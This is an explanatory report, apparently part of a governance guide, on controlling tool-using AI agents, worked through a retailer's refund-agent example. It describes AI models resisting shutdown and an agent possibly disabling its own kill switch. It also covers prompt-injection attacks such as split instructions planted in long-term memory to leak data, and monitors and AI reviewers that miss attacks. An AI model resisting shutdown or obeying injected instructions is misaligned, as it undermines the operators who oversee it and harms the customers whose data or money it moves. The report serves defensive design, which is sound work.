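IMDA contrasts structural and rule-based controls, which ordinary software enforces through fixed logic, with model-based and prompt-layer controls, which depend on a language model behaving as intended. The refund agent could have all four kinds.

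| Type of control | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The agent has no tool for changing bank details | Someone adds the tool, or leaves another route open |
| Rule-based | The enforcement point refuses any refund above the order's price | The rule has a gap, or the price in the database is wrong |
| Model-based | A second model reads outgoing emails and blocks abusive ones | The second model misjudges an email |
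| Prompt-layer | The instructions tell the agent never to refund more than the price | The agent's model does not follow them |

An instruction in the prompt makes some outputs less likely, but it doesn't enforce a limit, because nothing checks the finished tool call against it before the money is sent. In the Omega tests, crafted inputs led the models to plan malicious tool calls in 98% of cases. A stricter prompt might lower that figure, but the retailer could not know how much it would help against the next attack.

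Prompts are still worth writing. An agent whose prompt includes the refund policy makes fewer requests that the enforcement point has to refuse, and customers wait less. Model-based controls are useful for checks that can't be written as simple code, such as recognising a cruel email. IMDA accepts model-based safeguards for these risks, and advises companies to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

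Some controls do not actually constrain the agent. A monitor, for example, may flag an attack while the agent carries on. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested the effect of changing only whether a flag halts the run. When it did not, 48.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 10.8% when it did. All the remaining successes came from openly downloadable models, in runs where the flags never triggered a halt. A company buying a monitoring product should therefore ask whether an alert immediately stops the agent.

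### Least privilege: permissions for one task

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed the principle of least privilege for computer systems in general. Companies applied it more loosely, giving permissions to roles such as "customer service", because nobody had time to set new ones each time an employee took on a new task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), which grew out of a course project, argues that agents make task-by-task permissions practical. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task and cancel them when the task ends.

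For order 1873, the permissions could be narrow at each of the five levels that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes:

- the set of tools, so that the agent sees only those for orders, refunds and email;
- the individual call, so that the refund tool works only at the step that needs it;
- the arguments, which allow up to €40, for this order, to the original card;
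- the data that comes back, which includes the price and date but not the customer's home address;
- delegation, so that a sub-agent drafting the email cannot issue refunds.

IMDA adds that permissions should expire with the session or after a set time, that an agent should not be able to pass them on, and that employees should not be able to grant an agent permissions they do not have themselves. For example, if a clerk can approve refunds of up to €500, the clerk's agent should not be able to approve larger ones.

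Withholding permissions works regardless of how clever the agent is, because it cannot misuse a permission that the system never issued. But this only helps if the agent has no unneeded permissions elsewhere, and many agents have plenty. OpenClaw, for example, by default inherits the privileges of whoever installs it. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), it can read any file that person can read, including stored passwords and access keys.

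Working out which permissions a task needs is also difficult. If a model infers them from the customer's email, an attacker can request extra ones by email. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites an experiment in which leading models omitted some permissions the task required and granted sensitive ones it did not. Making the model generally stricter or more lenient would not fix this, because it would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

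The principle of least privilege sometimes leaves more than one acceptable set of permissions. Suppose the refund agent has to find out which card a customer used. Read access to all orders would be enough, and so would read access to all payments. Neither set contains the other, and the agent needs only one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for such cases in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. The smallest sufficient set was not unique for 3.2% of the Google tasks and for 29.8–33.3% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 mail, files and calendars. Privilege ratings often don't resolve the choice. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to one permission that opens 355 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) and another that opens 11. Someone at the retailer therefore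 has to decide which data is more sensitive.

It is risky to give an agent two tools and rely on it to choose the weaker one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes earlier tests on a benchmark called ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool than the task needed, and did so more often after a temporary failure. A brief fault in the ordinary refund tool could lead an agent to use the administrator's version in the same way, so the retailer should remove the agent's access to that version.

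Permissions that are too tight also cause problems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a system's estimate of the authority a task needs can be too narrow as well as too broad. When it is too narrow, the agent stops halfway and has to ask for more. If this happens twenty times a day, somebody will give the agent a broad permission and forget about it.

### Isolating files and networks

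Least privilege limits the tools an agent may use. If the agent gets around those limits, isolation reduces the damage it can do, because the environment it runs in contains little and has few connections to outside systems.

Anthropic argues for isolating both files and the network, because an agent can use whichever one is left open to get around the limits on the other. An agent with open network access can send out any secret it finds on disk, and one with free access to the disk may be able to rewrite its network restrictions. OpenAI runs its Codex coding agents with network access off by default and lets them edit files only in the current workspace.

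The refund agent needs to reach only three services: the order database, the payment system and the mail server. IMDA advises companies to send all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that controls which services the agent may contact and how often, and inspects the requests. It also warns against relying on containers alone. A container is a walled-off part of a computer that shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, and attackers sometimes break out. A separate machine is safer. Companies should also test the restrictions by trying the forbidden actions themselves, because a container's network settings can leave a written restriction without effect, and nobody will notice until a forbidden request gets through.

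The strongest form of isolation keeps sensitive data away from the model. Terminal 3, whose payroll agent works under a preset ceiling, stores salaries and bank details in secure hardware. The agent receives only reference numbers, so a prompt injection cannot extract salaries from it.

Isolation can also reduce interruptions, because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need much supervision. When GovTech introduced coding agents, developers could run them in sandboxes built into the operating system, where the agents could carry out some commands without asking for approval each time.

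But isolation cannot close a channel the agent needs for its job. The refund agent must send email, so it could leak data that way. The retailer can let it write only to the address on the order and build most of the message from a template, which leaves little room for another customer's details.

#### Agents that operate a whole screen

An enforcement point can check a refund request because the request has a name, an order number and an amount. A computer-use agent instead produces actions such as "click at position 612, 430", which could issue a refund or close a window depending on what is on the screen. To judge the click, the enforcement point would have to interpret the screen, usually with another model, which would make the control model-based.

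Google and several Singapore government agencies tested AI agents for public services. When a malicious chatbot told an agent to visit a web address, the agent sometimes did. In another test, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often entered personal details that the form did not need. IMDA suggests measures such as limiting agents to a list of permitted websites, but such a list would help only with the first problem.

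The retailer should put the limits in the systems behind the screen. It can give the agent its own login to the payment provider, with a refund ceiling that the provider enforces, and run the agent on a machine with nothing else on it. If the provider offers a dedicated refund tool, the retailer should use that instead of the screen.

### What tests of enforcement have found

Most researchers test enforcement on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, some with attacks hidden in the data. *AgentCap* (2026) used the full version, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones across banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. The researchers measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, how many it completed under attack, and how many attacks succeeded. To compare their system fairly with Progent, a rival system, they had to restore two attacks that Progent's published version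 switches off. Such details matter when reading security results because the choice of attacks affects the score.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that converts a company's written policy into rules for each tool call. The researchers tested it with Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models.

| Tasks and model | Attack success without rules | With rules, by AgentDojo's score | With rules, malicious call actually ran |
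|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Gemma | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Banking, Llama | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack, Gemma | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack, Llama | 59.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The last two columns differ because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if no harmful call went through, for example when the attacker only wanted the model to write something. On the travel tasks, 0.7% of attacks got through with Gemma and 1.4% with Llama. In one of these attacks, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy did not forbid.

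Despite the zeros for banking, the researchers report that injected payments still went to payees the user already knew, which AgentDojo's score did not count. They also found attacker-ordered deletions in nine of the office-work runs with Llama. The rules enforced the policy as written, but the policy had gaps. The refund agent could have the same problem if its rule allows refunds to "any card on file", because an attacker who has added a card to someone's account would pass the check.

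Blocking harmful calls can make an agent better at its job. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short checks on a call's arguments and the state of the database raised the number of tasks agents completed correctly, because without them the agents sometimes made a forbidden change that silently ruined the rest of the task. Likewise, if an agent refunds an order before checking whether it qualifies, no later step can make the result right.

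False refusals are the main drawback. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites an earlier study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, about 2,900 of the retailer's 9,900 valid refunds a month would go to a clerk. Reviewing them at €3 each would cost about €8,700, more than the €5,960 that the retailer loses with no reviews. Simple limits on amounts should do much better than monitors that judge whole sequences of actions, but a vendor that reports only how many attacks its product stopped leaves out how many legitimate actions it refused. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends reporting false denials, delay and the burden on users alongside the attack figures, and notes that the field has no agreed way to measure them.

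Speed is less of a problem. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds per decision, while tool calls typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. But the test was tiny. The slowest decision and the 95th percentile were both 0.745 milliseconds, which can only happen with a handful of measurements. The system also failed one test by refusing a delete command that it should have referred to the user. AgentWall ran on the same computer as the agent. A shared enforcement point that agents contact over a network will be slower, and when it fails, the agents that depend on it may stop working too. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge both drawbacks but give no measurements.

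All these teams tested systems they had built themselves. Their results show that enforcement can work against a known set of attacks, but are weaker evidence of how well it will work against an attacker who has read the rules.

### Stopping an agent

Permissions and caps deal with problems that someone foresaw. For unforeseen problems, people need to be able to intervene while the agent is running, either by shutting it down or by less drastic means.

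| Measure | What happens to the refund agent | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | It can issue at most 20 refunds an hour, slightly above the usual 14 | Refunds are rising and nobody knows why |
| Pause | It keeps its place in the task, but no tool call goes through | A clerk needs time to look |
| Isolate | It loses the payment system, the mail server and the network, and its files stay for investigators | Someone may have hijacked it |
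| Terminate | An operator ends its processes and cancels its permissions | The hijacking is certain, or isolation has failed |

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a similar series of escalating measures, from limits on the rate of tool calls to a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Having milder options helps because people will throttle an agent on suspicion alone but hesitate to shut down customer service for the whole country.

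The kill switch has to be outside the agent. A stop command typed into the chat is just more text for the model to interpret, and an agent stuck in a loop may not read it until it has finished. An agent with access to its own settings could also disable the switch, by mistake or because an attacker told it to. In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. IMDA therefore wants kill switches, network rules and logging on a separate control plane, which is infrastructure that the agent can't reach or change. Huawei's HarmonyOS rules similarly forbid agents on phones from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a program.

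A good place for the switch is the enforcement point. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, every authorisation first checks whether someone has stopped the agent, so the stop takes effect at the next action. If the operator only cancelled the agent's credentials, the agent might keep working until they expired. This check has to be fast because every action waits for it. The switch can't stop actions that bypass the enforcement point, so the retailer should also be able to cut the network connection.

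#### What keeps running afterwards

Stopping the main agent does not necessarily stop its sub-agents. If it has handed fifty complaints to five sub-agents, each with its own permissions, they may keep working. The retailer needs a record of which agent started which, and a stop function that cancels permissions along the whole delegation chain. It is easier to keep that chain short from the start. Anthropic's service for managed agents limits the depth of delegation and the number of agents that can run at once in a session.

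A stop procedure has to cover jobs the agent has already queued, which are easy to forget. The agent may have scheduled 200 emails for the morning or handed a batch of refunds to the payment system, and these jobs will still run after the agent has been stopped.

Stopping an agent is most awkward when a transaction is half finished. Suppose an operator stops the agent after the payment system has refunded €40 but before the agent has marked order 1873 as refunded. When the agent restarts, it finds an open complaint and pays again. Programmers prevent this by giving every refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same number. They also have the system record each step before it begins, so that whoever takes over can see how far the agent had got. The operator can then choose between stopping at once and letting the current refund finish.

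A drill should test all of this by having someone press the stop switch while the agent and its helpers are working, then count the refunds and emails that still go out.

#### Why a button is not enough

Suppose a fault makes the agent pay one €40 refund every second. If an employee notices after five minutes and stops the agent instantly, the retailer will have paid out €12,000. At night it might take an hour for someone to notice, and without a cap the retailer would lose €144,000. The €20,000 daily cap would stop the payments after about eight minutes, even if nobody noticed the fault. A fast agent therefore needs limits that trigger automatically, with the stop button kept for slower or more unusual failures that nobody set a limit for.

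### Reversing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent does not undo its past actions. How well the retailer can reverse them depends on who controls what the agent changed.

The retailer can restore its own files and databases from checkpoints, which are saved copies of an earlier state. If the agent has wrongly marked 300 orders as refunded, an engineer can restore last night's copy. Doing so also erases the correct changes employees have made since then, so it is often better to keep a record of each change and reverse only the agent's changes. Google Cloud recommends "undo stacks", which group related actions so an operator can reverse them together. A refund and the note on the order belong in one group, because reversing only the note would leave the records wrong.

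The retailer cannot undo a mistaken refund by restoring a checkpoint of the customer's bank account. It needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a request for repayment or a new charge that the customer agrees to. Compensation is rarely complete, because the customer may have spent the money, may refuse, or may be offended enough to shop elsewhere.

An agent cannot fully reverse a sent email. A correction tells the recipient that the first message was wrong, but if that message contained another customer's address, the recipient still has it. Mistakes like this have to be prevented, and the simplest way is to delay sending. The mail server could hold every message from the agent for ten minutes, during which the retailer can still delete it. An early failure also leaves less to repair if the agent updates the record first, pays second and sends the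 email last. A person can approve the few messages that could do serious harm before they go out.

IMDA advises companies to rebuild a compromised agent from a clean copy, because a restart can leave the cause in place. An attacker may have planted instructions in the agent's long-term memory, split up so that each looks innocent. In IMDA's example, one instruction is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another is to export any such collection to an external backup. The agent then leaks the data the next time it prepares a report. So somebody also has to review the old memory before loading it into the clean copy.

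### What the frameworks require

The best-known legal duty is in Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement matters a lot for agents because stopping one partway through a task can leave the work inconsistent, as when a refund agent has paid a customer but not recorded the payment. The Act does not define a safe state, so the developer has to define one for each kind of task.

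The AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for both "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. The combination suits agents better than one-click control alone, because a circuit breaker trips without a person having to act.

Singapore's OpenClaw case study is the most specific about recovery and about where to put the controls, which it places in a separate control plane. The Five Eyes guidance is most useful on permissions, because the agent in its hypothetical attack checked them only at start-up, and checking them on every call would close that gap.

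ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems in general, including whether people can observe and change a system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, and how much time and effort that handover takes. The effort of handover deserves more attention than it gets, because a clerk who takes over 50 half-finished complaints from a stopped agent needs time to understand each one while customers wait.

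None of these documents requires the retailer to build a stop button for its refund agent, which is not a high-risk system under the Act. The best reason to build one is that the retailer will have to pay for the refunds the agent issues.

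## Human approval and supervision

The €375 review threshold assumes that a clerk catches 80% of wrong refunds. In a recent test with a coding agent, people caught a much smaller share of dangerous actions. How well a person supervises an agent depends on what they see, how often the agent asks for approval, and what they can still change at that point.

### Four forms of oversight

The most familiar form of human supervision is the approval gate, where the agent must wait for a human decision. People can also approve a whole plan, watch the agent as it works, or review a sample of its actions afterwards.

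| Form | What a person at the retailer can change | What the person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One refund, before the money leaves | A pattern across many refunds that each look fine |
| Approving a plan | The goal, the method and the list of customers | Steps the agent adds or changes later |
| Watching, with power to interrupt | Whatever the agent has not yet done | Anything that happens too fast, or while attention drifts |
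| Reviewing a sample afterwards | The rules and permissions for future refunds | Every error outside the sample |

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a lamp and the agent prepares to refund 300 customers €40 each. A clerk who reads the whole plan may notice that the list includes people who have already returned their lamps, which is easy to miss when approving refunds one at a time because each request looks reasonable. Once the clerk approves the plan, the enforcement point must restrict the agent to the approved customers and amounts, or the agent could depart from the plan.

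People are bad at waiting for rare events, so supervising an agent by watching it is less thorough than it sounds. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts experiments from 1948 to 1950 in which the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people monitor a display for occasional signals. Their accuracy fell steeply within the first 30 minutes.

### What an approval request must contain

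A coding agent may ask for approval by showing a command and two buttons. To make a real decision, a person needs enough information to have a reason to refuse. If the refund agent wants to pay back €2,000 for a dining table that arrived cracked, the clerk's screen should show:

- **The action.** €2,000 for order 2210, to the card that paid for it.
- **Its effects.** The customer keeps the table, and a confirmation email goes out.
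- **Whether anyone can undo it.** The retailer can delete the email for ten minutes, but cannot reclaim the money without the customer's help.
- **The evidence.** The customer's photos, the courier's delivery record and the relevant clause of the returns policy.
- **The alternatives.** Ask for a clearer photo, send a new tabletop for €300, or refuse.

The enforcement point should generate the summary in an approval request from the tool call itself, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment to a stranger as a routine refund. The request should also offer alternatives to approving or refusing, because a clerk with only those two choices will often approve a doubtful refund to avoid upsetting a customer.

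IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. It suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan for complicated work and requiring a written reason for the decision on high-risk actions. It also suggests showing a confidence score where useful, but a high score could lead the reviewer to stop checking even when the agent is wrong.

Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the agent proposes to back up a database and tells the user that this is "a read-only operation". The command doesn't change the database, but it writes a full copy to disk, where other people may be able to read it. The explanation mentions where the copy will go, but a hurried user may stop reading at "read-only".

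### When the agent should ask, and whom

IMDA lists four triggers for human approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data for good, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

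Taken literally, the trigger for irreversible actions covers nearly everything the refund agent does, so the retailer has to combine it with a threshold amount, as the approval rule does. The trigger for unusual behaviour is more useful here because it can catch a strange €40 refund that no threshold would stop.

IMDA also advises companies to refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available or no approval policy covers it. For example, a large refund requested at 3 a.m. would wait until a reviewer is available in the morning.

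Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies can easily neglect authority. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to refuse a refund, or who has only 30 seconds for each case, does not really have it. The requirement about automation bias is the weakest, because a company can show reviewers a training slide without checking whether they catch more errors afterwards.

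Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. X0PA, a software company in IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. It shows them the reasons for each ranking and trains them to recognise typical failures, such as an agent misreading an unconventional career. These measures protect rejected applicants only if recruiters also look at people far down the ranking.

### OpenAI's three tiers

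OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early product that combined several forms of oversight. Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, used a web browser to shop, book and send email on a person's behalf. OpenAI classified tasks by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them, and used three kinds of safeguard:

- **Confirmation.** The agent asked the user before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted something.
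- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
- **Refusal.** The agent declined tasks such as bank transactions and share trading.

OpenAI first ran the agent without these safeguards on 100 realistic tasks. It made 13 harmful mistakes, eight of them easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With the safeguards, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it in a test set of 607 tasks. It also refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.

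OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which looks optimistic. If confirmation prompts appear in 92% of cases and the risk is spread evenly, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are shown to achieve a 90% reduction. Users had no chance to catch mistakes in the other 8% of cases, because the model itself triggered the prompts. An enforcement point that holds every payment for approval avoids that gap.

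A later model raised the confirmation rate to 94% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported 100% for the financial transactions in its tests. In July, ChatGPT agent took over Operator's main functions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a confirmation rate of 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 99.9% to 100% for critical actions such as payments. ChatGPT agent kept watch mode but was worse than the last version of Operator at refusing high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers (89% compared with 98%). OpenAI now labels its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated and directs readers to newer products. In Codex, its coding agent, users can now have another AI agent answer approval requests for them.

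### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

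Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions were also unrelated to danger, with about 32% supplying missing information or corrections and 17% made because the agent was slow or doing too much.

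Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. These questions help because they don't require anyone to be watching the agent. Anthropic concedes that the agent may not ask at the right moments. An agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions may also see no reason to ask.

When developers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

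Anthropic therefore argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run with fewer interruptions, but the argument is still convincing for most coding, because developers can test code before they release it. It is weaker for a €2,000 refund, which nobody can test before sending the money.

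People asked to approve individual actions rarely refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

A high approval rate can come from careful reviewers as well as careless ones. If 99% of refunds are correct, a reviewer who makes no mistakes approves 99% of them. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them requests that they should refuse.

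### How many errors reviewers catch

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because testers who click quickly see more prompts.

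The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They had no project of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But real errors are often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most manual approvals in its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The problem predates AI agents. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* also describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people working without the aid missed only 3%.

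The table applies different catch rates to the retailer. As before, a review costs €3 and 1% of refunds are wrong.

| Errors the clerk catches | Refund value above which review pays | Monthly gain from reviewing the 100 refunds of €2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | €375 | €1,300 |
| 20% | €1,500 | €100 |
| 13.6% | About €2,206 | A loss of €28 |
| 5% | €6,000 | A loss of €200 |

The retailer should measure its clerk's catch rate rather than assume that the clerk performs as badly as Anthropic's testers, because reviewing refunds is different work from coding. Depending on that rate, the approval gate can save €1,300 a month or lose money.

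Attention may also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code in public projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over a similar period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

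The number of comments may have fallen because the agents improved, since better code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of reduced effort, but they had no direct measure of code quality. Their study therefore supports the idea that reviewers become less careful but does not establish it.

### What a sample can reveal

The retailer relies on a clerk's random check of 200 small refunds a month to notice a rising error rate. If a share *p* of refunds is wrong and the clerk recognises every error in the sample, the chance of finding none is

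*(1 − p)²⁰⁰*

At an error rate of 1%, the retailer has about a 13% chance of seeing a clean month. At 5%, the chance is under 0.01%. A clean month is therefore strong evidence that the error rate has not reached 5%, but weak evidence that it is below 1%.

The number of errors the clerk finds each month is more informative than whether the clerk finds any. At an error rate of 1%, the clerk should find about two errors a month, and at 5% about ten. The retailer could investigate whenever the clerk finds six or more in a month. This rule would raise a false alarm about once in five years if the error rate were 1%, and would detect a rate of 5% in about 94% of months.

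These figures assume that the clerk recognises every error. If the clerk recognises only a share *d* of the errors, the chance of a clean month becomes *(1 − p × d)²⁰⁰*. With a 5% error rate and a clerk who recognises 20% of errors, the chance is again 13%, the same as with a 1% error rate and a clerk who recognises them all.

Random samples also often miss rare errors. A fault that affects one refund in 1,000 will be absent from the sample in about 82% of months, so the retailer should have someone check unusual refunds too, such as several sent to one address.

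### Keeping reviewers attentive

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often, at points where a person's decision matters. Two findings support this. The testers' catch rate fell in long sessions, and users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual commands. But users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they catch dangerous plans more often. At the retailer, the clerk decides on 100 large refunds a month, or about five per working day, which leaves time to look at photos and delivery records.

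IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. When errors are rare, it takes a long time to tell from rejection rates how well a reviewer catches them. If about 12 of 1,200 large refunds a year are wrong, a clerk who catches 80% of errors would reject about ten of them, and a clerk who catches 20% would reject two or three. If each clerk also wrongly rejects 1% of valid refunds, that adds about 12 rejections to each total and makes the two clerks harder to tell apart.

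Response times can also mislead. In the data of Yu and colleagues, the median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as reviewers wrote fewer comments. The code probably waited longer in the queue. A company should instead measure how long a reviewer has the request open.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tries to detect fading attention from changes in the style of reviewers' comments. Its classifier reached an F1 score of 0.74, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The classifier is too unreliable for judging an employee, but it could help a company decide whose work to check first.

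Seeded test errors measure attention more directly. The retailer could add ten fake refund requests a month to the clerk's queue, each with a mistake the clerk should notice. A clerk who catches 80% of errors will catch at least five of the ten in 99% of months, while one who catches 20% will catch that many in only 3%. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. The enforcement point must never pay a fake request, even if the clerk approves it, and the fakes must resemble real mistakes, or the clerk will learn to recognise them. If a clerk misses many of them, the retailer should check the workload and the approval screen before blaming the clerk.

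Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers their approval rate over time alongside the defects found later. They did not test these measures. A drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer knows less about the work.

### Letting another AI review the agent

Companies increasingly use AI to help or replace human reviewers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that coding agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly. OpenAI therefore built an AI reviewer that comments on code. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5-Codex* (2025), programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed more errors, so that programmers would keep trusting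 it. The 1999 flight experiment suggests that this is risky, because people may assume code is safe when the reviewer doesn't comment on it.

Other systems let the AI reviewer decide. In Codex, an agent works inside a sandbox and must request approval to do anything beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a separate agent can answer these requests. After a refusal, the coding agent must find a safer method or ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an alternative to frequent human approvals. Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often in this mode, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

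Claude Code's auto mode checks each tool call with a classifier designed to block destructive or irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's environment. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. A tired user may be least likely to notice a dangerous command at that point. Anthropic still advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

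In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. In a stress test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, however, auto mode failed to block 81% of actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

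The main objection to AI review is that the reviewer may make the same errors as the agent. If a customer sends a convincing fake photo of a cracked table, the agent may fail to detect the fake, and a second model may fail for the same reason. Two models from one developer, trained on similar data, are especially likely to have the same weaknesses. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but they would still miss 10% if they always failed on the same cases.

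Anthropic's experiment gives a rough indication of whether people and the classifier missed the same commands. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (about 5%). Using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0%, for the classifier alone, to 89.6%. An inattentive person therefore adds little to an AI reviewer. The experiment cannot show how often an agent and its AI reviewer fail together, because the researchers, not the agent, chose the commands.

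Giving the reviewer different evidence probably helps more than getting a second opinion on the same evidence. After the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. For the cracked table, the retailer could give the AI reviewer the courier's delivery record and the customer's refund history, and withhold the agent's own argument for paying. The retailer should also plant deliberate errors in the AI reviewer's queue and have a clerk check a random sample of the refunds it approves.

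## Auditability: records that let others reconstruct what an agent did

Some of the retailer's large refunds will be wrong even though a clerk approves them. Suppose a customer reports a crack in the top of a €2,000 dining table, order 2210, and the agent refunds the full price. Under the current returns policy, the retailer should have sent a new tabletop for €300. A month later, an auditor who wasn't involved has to work out what went wrong.

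### One wrong refund and the record it needs

The auditor's questions determine what the retailer has to record.

| The auditor's question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| When did each step happen? | The time |
| Which software acted? | The versions of the agent and the underlying model |
| On whose behalf? | The principal |
| What were the instructions? | The agent's instructions at the time, and the customer's request |
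| What information did the model receive? | The data the agent retrieved, with the version of each document |
| What did the agent try to do? | The tool call with all its parameters |
| What happened as a result? | The answer from the payment system |
| Which rule applied? | The enforcement point's decision and the version of the rule |
| Did a person agree? | The reviewer, the decision and what the screen showed |
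| What led to this step? | A link to the parent step |

A shortened trace of the refund might look like this. Each entry would also name the retailer as principal and give the versions of the agent, the model and the instructions.

| Step | Parent | Time | Actor | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 14:00:03 | Mail server | Delivers the customer's email and photo | Task opened |
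| 2 | 1 | 14:00:09 | Agent | Looks up order 2210 | Dining table, €2,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 14:00:14 | Agent | Retrieves the returns policy | Version 11 |
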